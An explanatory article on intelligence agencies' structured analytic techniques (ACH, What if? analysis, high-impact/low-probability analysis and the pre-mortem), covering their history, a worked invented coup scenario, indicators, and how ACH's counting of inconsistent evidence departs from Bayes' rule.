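# Structured analytic techniques: how they work, whether they improve judgment, and their use on AI safety plans

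## Why intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure for an analyst's reasoning, meant to expose assumptions and reduce bias. The name comes from the United States intelligence agencies, which teach the techniques to their analysts. Some take ten minutes and a sheet of paper, while others take a team days.

Four of the techniques deal with surprise or rival explanations. In the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst rates each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In a What if? analysis, the analyst assumes that an unexpected event has happened and explains how it came about. In a high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst takes an event judged unlikely and works out what could lead to it and what would follow. In a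 pre-mortem, team members assume that their plan has failed and each write down why. Developers of advanced AI systems also have to plan for unprecedented events, which makes these techniques natural candidates for testing their safety plans. Whether they are suitable depends largely on how much they have improved judgment in intelligence analysis.

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former intelligence officers, wrote the standard textbook on structured techniques. In the extracts collected in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), they contrast these techniques with the older habit of expert judgment, in which a specialist's reasoning stays private until a draft report appears. A structured technique puts each step on paper, where colleagues can criticize it. Heuer and Pherson also distinguish structured techniques from quantitative methods such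 as Bayesian inference, which calculates how far new evidence should shift a probability. Quantitative methods need graduate training, but analysts can use structured techniques without knowing statistics. This made the techniques easy to spread through a large workforce, but it also meant that most of them reached analysts without being checked against the rules of probability.

### From Heuer's book to the reforms after 2001

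The idea behind structured analytic techniques predates the name. In the 1980s Jack Davis, who taught analysis at the CIA, began to write about "alternative analysis", meaning weighing other explanations and seeing events from the other country's side. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, pressed for what he called linchpin analysis, in which analysts would name the "drivers" of a situation, meaning its key variables, and the "linchpins", the assumptions about those drivers that their argument depended on. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* takes its account of MacEachin's work from Davis's introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the book that most influenced the movement.

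Heuer's book gathers articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He drew on the experimental psychology of the time to argue that people take in information through "mental models", sets of expectations built up by experience. These models let experts make sense of a flood of reports but also make them slow to notice reports that do not fit. Heuer thought that warning analysts about this would do little good, because knowing about a bias does not remove it. He recommended tools that make analysts spell out their reasoning, and of these he developed ACH most fully. A year after the book came out, according to the National Academies, the CIA opened its Sherman Kent School for Intelligence Analysis, which became the main centre for teaching such tools.

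Few analysts used these techniques at first. *Making Sense of Transnational Threats* (2004), by Warren Fishbein of the Kent School and Gregory Treverton of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the agencies came to regard alternative analysis as essential only in the 1990s, and that in practice analysts used it sporadically, adding it to arguments they had already finished. The paper also describes a case in which officers foresaw a threat but officials did not act on it. Early in 1941, senior US Navy officers wrote a secret report on the possibility of a torpedo attack by carrier aircraft. Officials read it with interest but shelved it, and they were unprepared when Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

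Two failures then turned structured techniques from a minority interest into policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics charged that analysts had focused on the danger of bombs aboard aircraft and lost sight of the danger that an aircraft could itself be used as a bomb. Fishbein and Treverton credit the phrase "failure of imagination" to the columnist Thomas Friedman. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, took up the idea in its July 2004 report, which put imagination first among four kinds of failure, ahead of policy, capabilities and management. The commission urged the government to make the exercise of imagination routine.

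The other failure was a joint estimate of October 2002, in which the agencies told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded in July 2004 that the agencies had overstated most of the estimate's key judgments or lacked the reporting to support them. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had weapons programmes, which was so strong that managers never used their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. RAND researchers, who interviewed analysts at the government's request, observed that the inquiries into September 11th had focused mainly on relations between the CIA and the FBI, although the quality of analysis was also central.

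These failures call for somewhat different remedies. Analysts gave too little thought before September 2001 to the kind of attack that occurred, and over Iraq to the possibility that their settled belief was false. "What if?" analysis, high-impact/low-probability analysis and the pre-mortem mainly address the first problem, and ACH mainly addresses the second, but reformers tended to recommend the whole set.

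The CIA moved first, setting up a group in its Directorate of Intelligence in 2003 to learn from the Iraqi weapons case. From 10 to 12 May 2004, the CIA's head of analysis took every analyst and manager in the directorate off normal duties for a compulsory half-day on the basics of the craft. The summary in the CIA's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004) includes a call for "contrarian analyses" and for regular review of old judgments. It also lists what policymakers want from analysts, including proof that the analyst has examined all the alternatives and knows every reason for doubting the conclusion.

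Congress followed in December 2004 with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The act required the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried out "alternative analysis" where appropriate. Pherson later discouraged that phrase because it suggested an optional supplement, and he wanted the techniques to count as ordinary good practice. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for all analytic work, and revised it in 2015. The directive requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, separate their assumptions from the reporting and consider alternatives, but lets them choose the technique. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce,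 describes the techniques as a way of meeting these standards.

### The Tradecraft Primer and its three families

The handbook most analysts encountered was the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, from the Kent School. Its introduction begins with the "mind-set" challenge: the world is complicated, information is incomplete and ambiguous, adversaries hide their intentions, and the human mind is limited.

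The public copy of the Primer is dated March 2009, and the CIA (2007) still listed it as its latest publication on a web page last updated in May 2009. The first edition is older. It almost certainly existed by early 2008, because in March of that year the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, issued its own *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) as a companion to the Kent School's. The first edition most probably dates from 2005, because its title includes the term "structured analytic techniques", which Heuer and Pherson say the agencies first used that year.

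The Primer's drafters chose twelve techniques and sorted them into three families.

| Family | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Make assumptions and arguments easier to see | Key assumptions check; quality of information check; indicators or signposts of change; analysis of competing hypotheses |
| Contrarian | Challenge the current view | Devil's advocacy; Team A/Team B; high-impact/low-probability analysis; What if? analysis |
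| Imaginative thinking | Open up new perspectives and scenarios | Brainstorming; outside-in thinking; red team analysis; alternative futures analysis |

Indicators are observable events that analysts list in advance and then watch for. In devil's advocacy, one analyst builds the best case against the prevailing view. In Team A/Team B, two groups argue for competing interpretations of the same evidence. In outside-in thinking, analysts start with broad forces, such as economic or technical change, and consider how they could affect the problem. A red team tries to think and act as the adversary would.

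The drafters classed What if? analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis as contrarian, although both require imagination, because analysts use them to challenge a confident consensus that some event will not happen. Fishbein and Treverton instead grouped What if? analysis with scenario planning, as a way to widen the range of outcomes by varying an assumption, and treated high-impact/low-probability analysis as a variant of it. They classed devil's advocacy and red teams as the contrarian methods. The classification affects what counts as success. An imaginative exercise succeeds if it yields possibilities that nobody had listed, but a contrarian one can succeed with a single scenario if it reduces unjustified certainty.

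The Primer's twelve techniques do not include the pre-mortem. Fishbein and Treverton had recommended in 2004 that managers give analysts time for pre-mortems, and Heuer and Pherson included them in their catalogue of about fifty techniques.

### Concepts for assessing a judgment

Psychologists and statisticians have precise words for the ways in which a judgment can go wrong, and the later experiments depend on them.

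Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. Fishbein and Treverton give the French army of 1940 as an example. Its intelligence staff, perhaps the best in the world at the time, had concluded that the main German attack would come across the Belgian plain. The general staff held to this view even after aerial photographs showed German engineers building pontoon bridges near the Ardennes forest and German reconnaissance flights traced what proved to be the invasion route.

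Evidence is diagnostic when it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and so helps to distinguish them. Heuer gave the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, an analyst can collect many reports that fit a favoured hypothesis and learn nothing about which hypothesis is right if the reports fit its rivals equally well.

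The base rate is the probability of a hypothesis before one considers the evidence of the particular case. Suppose that coups occur in 2 of every 100 years in countries of a certain kind, that unusual troop movements precede 80% of coups, and that such movements also occur in 10% of quiet years. Troop movements are then strongly diagnostic, since they are eight times as probable before a coup as in a quiet year. But 1,000 such years would include 20 with coups, 16 of them with troop movements, and 980 quiet years, 98 of them with troop movements. Only 16 of the 114 years with troop movements, about 14%, would have a coup. An analyst who looked at the evidence alone would greatly overestimate the chance of a coup.

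A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. If an analyst gives a 70% chance that a government will survive the year and a 45% chance that it will fall, the two add up to 115%, so at least one must be wrong. Coherence is convenient for researchers because they can check it without waiting for the outcome.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated analyst gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. To be fully accurate, a forecaster must also give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

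### What a technique might improve

Advocates have claimed several benefits for structured techniques, and these can come apart.

The most obvious way a structured technique might help is by leading analysts to the right answer more often. It might instead improve calibration, leaving an analyst's favoured answer unchanged but bringing their stated confidence closer to what the evidence warrants. Moving from 95% to 70% confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction would have been valuable, even for an analyst who still thought it did.

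A technique might also widen the range of outcomes that analysts and their readers consider. This can make their judgments less accurate at the same time, because vivid stories about unlikely events may lead people to overestimate how likely those events are. Fishbein and Treverton add that attention to improbable outcomes can draw money and effort away from more likely threats. They also think structured argument best suits bounded questions, where analysts can list the possible answers and look for evidence against each. Terrorist networks and other fast-changing groups, they argue, involve too many causes and too little reliable data to rule hypotheses out, so an organisation does better to make a constant habit of asking how it might be wrong.

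Finally, a technique can make reasoning easier for others to check. Analysts told Heuer and Pherson that one of the greatest benefits was that disagreements got a serious hearing early in the work, and that a set procedure made arguments less personal. Readers who can see the assumptions can also replace them and find out whether the conclusion changes. Even when the answer is wrong, readers with enough time and knowledge can go through the ratings in a matrix and find the mistakes.

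An experiment that scores answers against a known truth measures something different from a review that counts the outcomes a report mentions, so a technique that does well in one may not do well in the other.

### Face validity

The agencies had little evidence of this sort when they began to teach the techniques widely. Heuer and Pherson defended the techniques as having "face validity". In the passage that Artner and colleagues quote, a technique has face validity if it was designed to address a proven problem in human thinking and appears to do so successfully. The term comes from psychological testing, where a test has face validity if it appears to measure what it should.

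The argument has some force. Many experiments have documented the biases, and an analyst who must write down five explanations will at least consider more than one. It was reasonable for an agency that had just made a grave error to adopt the techniques before trial results were available.

This argument is weak because a technique can appear to work when it doesn't. People who take a remedy at the height of a cold usually feel better soon afterwards even if the remedy does nothing, and an analyst who finishes a long exercise feels more thorough whether or not the answer has improved. A procedure that removes one error may also introduce another, for instance by drawing attention to the evidence of the case and away from the base rate. If a technique raises confidence without raising accuracy, calibration gets worse. In 2008, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that the more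 techniques they used on a problem, the more confidence they would have in their assessments, but that added confidence is justified only if the techniques work.

Heuer and Pherson's textbook included procedures for evaluating the techniques, and they expected some to be dropped after performing poorly in tests. But Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis.

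## How three techniques for imagining the unexpected are carried out

Most countries change little from one month to the next, so an analyst who predicts more of the same is usually right. According to the CIA training aid *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), long calm periods accustom analysts to seeing the continuity they expect. This habit misleads them in the rare year when a government falls or a war begins. Evidence of the change is usually sparse beforehand and often conflicts with most other reports. People use high-impact/low-probability analysis, What if? analysis and the pre-mortem to think through an unexpected event without waiting for such evidence.

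An invented case will show how the techniques differ. Suppose an allied president has been in office for nine years. His country hosts an American air base, and its security services share reports on a terrorist group. The army, which has overthrown two earlier governments, is fighting an insurgency in the north. An election is due in October. The analysts who follow the country think there is a 95% chance that the president will be in office at the end of the year. Analysts have been wrong about such governments before. The CIA's examples of intelligence failure include the fall of friendly governments in Iraq in 1958 and in Iran in 1978–79.

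### High-impact/low-probability analysis

Analysts use this technique when everyone agrees that an event is unlikely, so nobody has thought hard about what it would mean. They ask what would follow if the event happened, and how it could come about. They aim to correct the tendency to assume that an unlikely event is not worth preparing for.

Analysts must first choose an event, because there are too many unlikely ones to examine them all. In late 2011 one research director asked her analysts what kind of event would get them called in at two o'clock on a weekend morning. The CIA also suggests a regular "discontinuity audit", a survey in which analysts rate the relative risks of events such as serious civil disorder, a grave economic downturn or the fall of the government. In the invented case, the fall of the president is an obvious choice because of the air base.

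The analysts then define the outcome precisely. "Instability" is too vague, because it could mean anything from a strike to a civil war. "The army removes the president before 31 December" is better. A popular uprising that removed him would be a separate outcome, because generals might want to keep the alliance, while a crowd might blame the Americans for having supported him.

With the outcome fixed, the analysts work out its consequences. Some are direct: American aircraft might lose the base, and the reports on the terrorist group might stop. Later, the insurgents could gain ground while the army is busy in the capital, and a rival power could offer the new rulers money and weapons. Such effects can spread far. In Iran, militants took American embassy staff hostage soon after the Shah fell, and the revolution set off the second oil shock of the 1970s.

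The team then works out paths to the event. Specialists on the country know its politics best but are also the most used to its government surviving, so the team should include colleagues who have watched governments fall elsewhere. The team looks for triggers, which are incidents that move large numbers of previously passive or frightened people to act against a government. The CIA lists local protests that snowball, disasters that the authorities handle badly, a leader's illness, a rigged election and a mismanaged war. It adds that most governments can survive one or two triggers unless these come in quick succession or the government responds badly. A plausible path for the allied president therefore needs more than one bad event. In one version, a summer flood exposes the incompetence of his ministers, observers reject the October election result, and police then fire on a crowd.

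For each path, the analysts list indicators that events are following it. They also look for things that could deflect events from it, such as paying soldiers on time or inviting foreign election observers early enough to watch voter registration.

The result is a short paper for policymakers. It can keep the main judgment that the president will probably survive, and add what is at stake, how the president could fall, which signs to watch for and what precautions are possible. Policymakers can act on it without changing their minds about the odds. If losing the base would cost $2 billion, a 3% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $60 million. A $10 million agreement with a second airfield that halved the damage would save $30 million on average, so it would be worth making.

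The technique's main difficulty is that sums like that one need an estimate of the probability, which the procedure doesn't supply. If the chance were 0.3%, the same agreement would save only $3 million on average and would be a waste, yet most people would call both that chance and the earlier one "low probability". The CIA acknowledges that analysts generally think the probabilities of such events are low when they are really uncertain or variable. For example, the president's risk might be tiny in March and much larger in the two weeks after a disputed election.

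A paper also achieves little unless somebody acts on it, as the Navy's shelved report of 1941 showed. Earlier, in a 1932 war game, about 150 American carrier aircraft "attacked" the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor shortly before dawn on a Sunday, and the umpires at first declared the attack a total success. The CIA cites an academic assessment that American commanders failed to absorb the lessons, although Japanese planners seem to have studied the exercise closely.

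### What if? analysis

In What if? analysis, analysts assume that an unexpected event has already happened. They write down the prevailing judgment, that the president will stay in power through the year, and set it aside. They then imagine that it is January and that he lost power in November, and try to explain how it happened.

The CIA recommends treating the event as past because this lets analysts sidestep "irresolvable debates" over its likelihood and study its possible causes and signposts instead. Colleagues who disagree about whether the president might fall, for example, can spend a whole meeting on the odds with no new evidence to settle the question. The technique is also meant to correct straight-line extrapolation, the assumption that a trend will continue.

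An analyst can do this alone, though a team is more likely to find several stories. The work runs backwards, and at each step the analysts ask what must already have been true for the next thing to happen. In the invented case they might reason as follows:

1. In mid-November the defence minister tells the president to leave, because units in the capital have refused an order to clear the main square.
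2. For the soldiers to refuse, they must have had a grievance and must have expected other units to refuse as well. Their pay is three months late, and officers in different garrisons have been in touch with one another.
3. For the square to be full, something must have brought out people who usually stay at home. A week earlier the police shot two students, and a video of it spread across the country.
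4. For the students to be protesting, they must have thought the October election was stolen. Foreign observers had rejected the count.
5. For the pay to be late, the treasury must have been short of money. The currency fell in the summer, and the government spent its reserves on holding down the price of fuel.

By working backwards, the analysts have found a detail they might otherwise have missed. In this story, the president's fate depends on junior officers in the capital. Most reporting on an army is about its generals, so the team can now ask whether anyone is collecting information about the lower ranks.

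They should also write a second story that is independent of the first. The president might fall ill and go abroad for treatment, with no agreed successor, while two rivals in his own party bargain with the army. If both stories depend on what the army does, its loyalty matters even more than the analysts thought. If the stories have little in common, no single sign will warn of both.

Each story needs checking against what analysts know about how governments fall. For military coups, the CIA suggests five conditions:

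- The officers come from a privileged class at odds with the rest of society.
- The army sees itself as the guardian of the state or the constitution.
- The country faces a serious security crisis.
- The army and the civilian leadership are in conflict.
- Ambitious officers despise the politicians or their own commanders.

The allied country meets two of these, because its army has intervened before and is now fighting an insurgency. The analysts still need to find out whether it meets the other three. The CIA advises asking the same questions about the police and the domestic security services and repeating the check over time to see whether conditions are getting worse.

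Finally, the analysts reason forward from the event to its effects. What if? analysis shares this step with high-impact/low-probability analysis, and the two differ mainly in emphasis. Analysts writing a high-impact paper have to persuade readers that the event deserves attention, so they devote much of the argument to its consequences. In a What if? paper, they take the event's importance for granted and spend most of their space on how it came about. They write one or more short histories of the event, each with its list of indicators, and should label them clearly as hypothetical.

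A team that follows this procedure will always produce a story, because it assumed the ending at the start. The same steps would produce an equally neat account of the president winning in a landslide. A neat story is therefore not evidence that the event is likely. Experiments discussed later test whether imagining an event leads people to overestimate its probability.

### What makes an indicator useful

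The stories and paths are useful in practice mainly for their indicators. Few readers will remember a scenario six months later, but a list of signs to watch for gives someone a reason to return to it.

The CIA requires an indicator to be valid, meaning that it gives some evidence of where events are heading, and observable, meaning that someone can collect information on it. Many promising signs meet only one of these requirements, as these candidates from the invented case show.

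| Possible sign | Is it valid? | Is it observable? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition leaders call the president a tyrant | Hardly, because they do so every year | Yes, in any newspaper |
| Junior officers privately lose faith in the president | Yes, this is the heart of the first story | Only with sources in the barracks |
| Army pay falls more than a month behind | Yes, since unpaid soldiers have a grievance in common | Yes, soldiers and shopkeepers will talk about it |
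| The president replaces several commanders near the capital | Yes, but it may mean that he is frightened or that he has made himself safer | Yes, through official announcements and embassy contacts |

The more diagnostic a sign is, the more valid it is as an indicator. In the earlier example of countries where coups occur in 2% of years, suppose that rumours of a plot circulate in 90% of years with a coup and 60% of quiet years. Hearing the rumours then raises the chance of a coup only to about 3%. Suppose instead that several commanders are suddenly replaced in 50% of years with a coup and 5% of quiet years. Seeing this raises the chance to about 17%. The replacements are far more informative than the rumours, even though they accompany fewer coups, because they are rare in quiet years.

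The replacements are also an imperfect indicator, because half of the coups occur without them. A year without replacements lowers the chance of a coup only from 2% to about 1%. Each path therefore needs several indicators, and analysts should be slow to feel reassured when one doesn't appear.

The best indicators are often things an actor must do and cannot easily fake. The CIA gives three reasons why watching military preparations remains useful. A state has to prepare before it can go to war, outsiders can see much of the preparation, and mobilising is too expensive and disruptive for a state to do lightly or as a bluff. An angry speech is weaker evidence of intent because it is easy to make. Coup plotters are harder to watch than armies on a border because their plan depends on secrecy.

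Triggers often make bad indicators for a similar reason. The CIA rates their predictability as very low (snowballing local protests and power grabs by members of the elite), low (natural disasters) or moderate (a leader's illness or a rigged election). In Tunisia, the unrest that drove out President Ben Ali in 2011 began with a minor quarrel between a fruit vendor and a local official, which no list of signs would have included. Analysts can instead watch how fragile a government has become, so that they know how much damage a chance event could do. The CIA suggests looking for breaches of the unwritten bargain between rulers and ruled, such as blatant election fraud, flagrant corruption or violence against unarmed protesters, especially when pictures of them can spread widely.

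An indicator also needs a threshold that the analysts write down in advance, such as "pay more than thirty days late in two brigades" rather than "discontent in the army", which can be true of any army at any time. Without one, analysts who expect the president to survive can explain away each bad sign as it arrives. Somebody then has to review the list on fixed dates. In the CIA's audits, analysts report whether each risk is rising or falling, why, and what they are and are not seeing.

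Even a good list seldom shows when an event will happen. Timing is generally the hardest part of warning, so the CIA advises analysts who are unsure to give an "intermediate" warning. In the invented case, they might write in September that late pay and a doubtful voter register have made the government more vulnerable, and describe what its fall would mean, without predicting it.

### The pre-mortem

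The pre-mortem is not one of the Primer's twelve techniques and came from outside intelligence work. Gary Klein, a cognitive psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, set out the usual procedure in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. The exercise is older than the article, but this is the version the CIA later cited. The name plays on "post-mortem" because the exercise looks for causes of failure while the plan can still be changed.

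Klein designed it for teams with a plan. In the invented case, suppose American officials have a plan to help the allied government through its election, with money for observers, training for the police and new crowd-control equipment. The people who wrote the plan and those who will carry it out meet once it is complete enough to explain, but before it starts.

The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention. The leader then goes round the room, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They continue until they have recorded every reason. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

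The election team's lists might include these reasons:

- The observers arrived after the fraud, which took place during the registration of voters.
- The crowd-control equipment appeared in the video of the shooting, with American markings on it.
- The one official whom the generals trusted moved to another post in July.
- Nobody had decided what to do if the president himself stole the election.

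Most of these concern what the planners did or failed to do. A What if? analysis could easily have missed them, because it examines the country and leaves out the planners.

The pre-mortem is meant to counter two related problems: people who have worked hard on a plan become too invested in it to see its weaknesses, and colleagues who do see them often keep quiet. The CIA describes similar pressures among analysts, who may hold back a warning because they fear crying wolf, being wrong, upsetting a consensus or annoying their superiors. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so finding faults is the task and no longer looks disloyal. Team members also write down their reasons alone before the manager speaks, so junior members cannot simply follow the manager's lead. The experiments described later test whether this leads teams to better plans.

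### The CIA's pre-mortem of a judgment

Intelligence analysts produce judgments more often than plans, so the CIA adapted the exercise to judgments. In its version, analysts assume that their current judgment is "spectacularly wrong" and that an unexpected upheaval has already taken place, then work backwards to find plausible reasons for the intelligence failure. The CIA recommends the exercise particularly for judgments that a system will remain stable, such as the one about the allied president.

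The starting point sounds almost identical to that of a What if? analysis, since in both the president has fallen. The questions then diverge. In a What if? analysis the team explains why the government fell, while in the CIA's pre-mortem it explains why its own analysts did not expect it. The CIA mentions gaps in knowledge, attention to the wrong subjects, bad assumptions, faulty reasoning and cognitive biases as possible causes. For the invented case the answers might be these:

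- Nearly all the reporting on the army came from generals who owed their posts to the president.
- The analysts took the absence of protest as a sign of support, although people were afraid to protest.
- Each estimate repeated the last one, and nobody had gone back to the original evidence for four years.
- The analysts asked whether he would survive but never whether he would remain an ally.

The last answer reveals a failure that no story of a coup would. The president could stay in office all year, as forecast, and still expel the Americans from the base in return for a rival's support. The forecast would then be correct but of little use to the people who relied on it.

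The team also uses the answers differently than in Klein's version, where planners can change their plan to make failure less likely. Analysts cannot keep the government in power, but they can ask for reporting from the lower ranks, recheck an old assumption, or lower their confidence from 95% to a level they can better defend. The exercise produces a list of such repairs that the team can work through before the estimate goes out.

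The CIA's brief instructions for the exercise omit the silent individual writing that Klein's version depends on. A team that only discusses how it might be wrong may hear mostly from its senior members, who often made the judgment under review. Analysts who want to guard against this would do well to restore the silent writing.

The same training aid also uses "premortem" for an exercise that examines a possible victim's defences. Analysts imagine that a surprise attack has succeeded and look for the weaknesses that allowed it. They do this alongside "defensive casing", a critical survey of one's own defences. In the invented case, a team might assume that terrorists had got into the air base and ask which gate they used. This is closer to Klein's exercise than the pre-mortem of a judgment is, because the people in charge of the base can fix the weakness the team finds.

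The CIA pairs the pre-mortem with a review of "predictable surprises", an idea from a 2004 book by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. These are problems that get worse over time, will probably end in a crisis unless somebody changes course, and continue because leaders ignore or play down the warnings. The allied government's fuel subsidy could be one. Economists may have complained for years that the treasury cannot afford it, while each minister leaves it to the next. In this review, analysts look for reasons that people have given openly and to no effect, whereas a pre-mortem is meant to bring out reasons that people have kept to themselves.

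A pre-mortem can also suggest new explanations for evidence the team already has. The CIA lists this as a benefit, along with preventing analysts from settling on an answer too early. Suppose analysts read that a garrison commander has sent his family abroad, and they take it for a medical trip. After spending an hour assuming they were wrong, they may notice that the trip also fits a planned coup, or a commander who fears being blamed for defeats in the north. They then need a way to decide between the three explanations.

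## How the analysis of competing hypotheses works and where it departs from probability theory

Most people given three explanations for the garrison commander's absent family would pick the one that seems most likely and check whether the other reports fit it. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, calls this "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an answer that seems good enough. But the other reports usually fit the rival explanations too. Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) so that analysts would compare all the explanations at once. They do this on paper because few people can keep five hypotheses in mind while working through a lot of evidence.

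The general idea is much older. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, an online essay, likens ACH to the "method of multiple working hypotheses" that the geologist T. C. Chamberlin wrote about in 1897. Heuer added a fixed procedure and a matrix.

### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and expected signs that nobody has seen.
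3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate it as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant for each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword, merge or add hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
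6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

In the first step, Heuer tells analysts to keep any hypothesis they have not disproved, even if no evidence supports it. He illustrates this with the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. American agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon, but there would also have been none if India was hiding its preparations. An analyst who had listed "India is preparing a test and concealing it" as a hypothesis would have had to ask whether American intelligence could have seen through the concealment.

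### A matrix for the Tokyo attack

The CIA's Primer illustrates ACH with the March 1995 attack in which members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. It compares four hypotheses about the group: that it was a "kooky cult", a terrorist group, a political movement or a criminal group.

Suppose an analyst had asked the question a few weeks before the attack. The matrix below uses facts that were public by then, but the choice of facts and the ratings are illustrative. C stands for consistent and I for inconsistent.

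| Evidence | Kooky cult | Terrorist group | Political movement | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers revere a leader who predicts the end of the world | C | C | I | I |
| The group ran candidates for parliament in 1990 | C | I | C | I |
| Members give it large sums of money | C | C | C | C |
| Police suspect members of a kidnapping | I | C | I | C |
| A newspaper reports chemical traces of sarin near its compound | I | C | I | I |
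| Number of inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The analyst fills in the matrix row by row, which shows whether each item fits some hypotheses better than others. This is easy to miss when considering one hypothesis at a time. The gifts of money fit all four hypotheses, so the analyst can delete that row at step 4.

The hypotheses also need rewording at that step, because the Primer's versions overlap. A kooky cult can be a terrorist group, and Aum Shinrikyo was both. The analyst could change the first hypothesis to "an eccentric group with no plans for violence". Otherwise the hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, and the analyst can't divide 100% probability among them.

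At step 5 the analyst counts the items of evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis. Heuer considers the hypothesis with the fewest probably the most likely, so the terrorist group ranks first here. He calls this only a "rough ranking" because some evidence matters more than the rest.

Step 6 then shows that the result depends on the newspaper's report. Without it, the kooky cult and the terrorist group tie with one mark each. An analyst with spare time should therefore check who took the soil samples and whether something else could have left the same chemicals, such as the gas attacks that the group said its enemies were making. The matrix is useful here even if the ratings are crude, because it identifies the one report that separates a harmless group from a dangerous one.

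### Why analysts count the evidence against a hypothesis

The totals in the last row ignore every C. Heuer excludes them because an analyst can compile a long list of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis. Troop movements near a border fit a coming attack, but they also fit a bluff meant to win concessions. Clear evidence against a reasonable hypothesis is harder to find, and Heuer argues that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject the hypothesis.

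He supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other sequences and hearing whether they fitted. People who suspected "ascending even numbers" would try 8, 10, 14, hear that it fitted, and grow more confident. The rule was any three ascending numbers, so one try with odd numbers would have exposed the mistake. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had found the rule. When other researchers repeated the experiment, none of the 51 participants got it right the first time.

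The logic behind the count is usually credited to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can never prove a general law but one counterexample can refute it. Heuer presents the rejection of hypotheses as a basic principle of science, though he cites Wason for it, not Popper.

David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist and one of the technique's main critics, has pointed out that Popper's argument concerns universal claims, such as "all swans are white". Most questions in intelligence are about particular cases, such as whether the commander is planning a coup. A report that he has asked for a transfer to a quiet province makes that hypothesis less likely but cannot refute it, because he may be trying to reassure the president or the report may be false.

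Heuer concedes that intelligence evidence has only a probabilistic relationship to the hypotheses, so an analyst can seldom eliminate one entirely. He thinks this weakens the case for trying to refute hypotheses but gives no reason to go back to confirming them. That is fair, but analysts can also weigh each item of evidence by how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another, whichever one it favors. In *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, published in the CIA's own journal, Niemoczynski (2025) argues for abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that would best account for the facts. This gives a hypothesis credit for what it explains, which the count in ACH never does.

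### Bayes' rule and a worked case

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the part of probability theory that governs how far evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. If A is three times as probable as B, the odds are 3 to 1. When new evidence arrives:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)**

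The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how diagnostic the evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the odds. In the earlier example of troop movements and coups, the rule multiplies the starting odds of 2 to 98 by 8 to give 16 to 98, which is a probability of 14%, the same as before.

An analyst with several items of evidence can multiply their likelihood ratios if the items are independent given each hypothesis. That is, if the analyst knew which hypothesis was true, learning one item would not help predict the others.

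In an invented case with two hypotheses and three independent items of evidence, an analyst marks an item "inconsistent" with a hypothesis whenever its probability under that hypothesis is below 0.5.

| Item | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Inconsistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | B |
| All three | 0.1215 | 0.0303 | |

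A has two marks against it and B has one, so the count favours B. But the three items would appear together in about 122 of every 1,000 cases where A is true and about 30 of every 1,000 where B is true. The evidence therefore favours A by about 4 to 1. If A and B were equally probable at the start, A is now about 80% probable.

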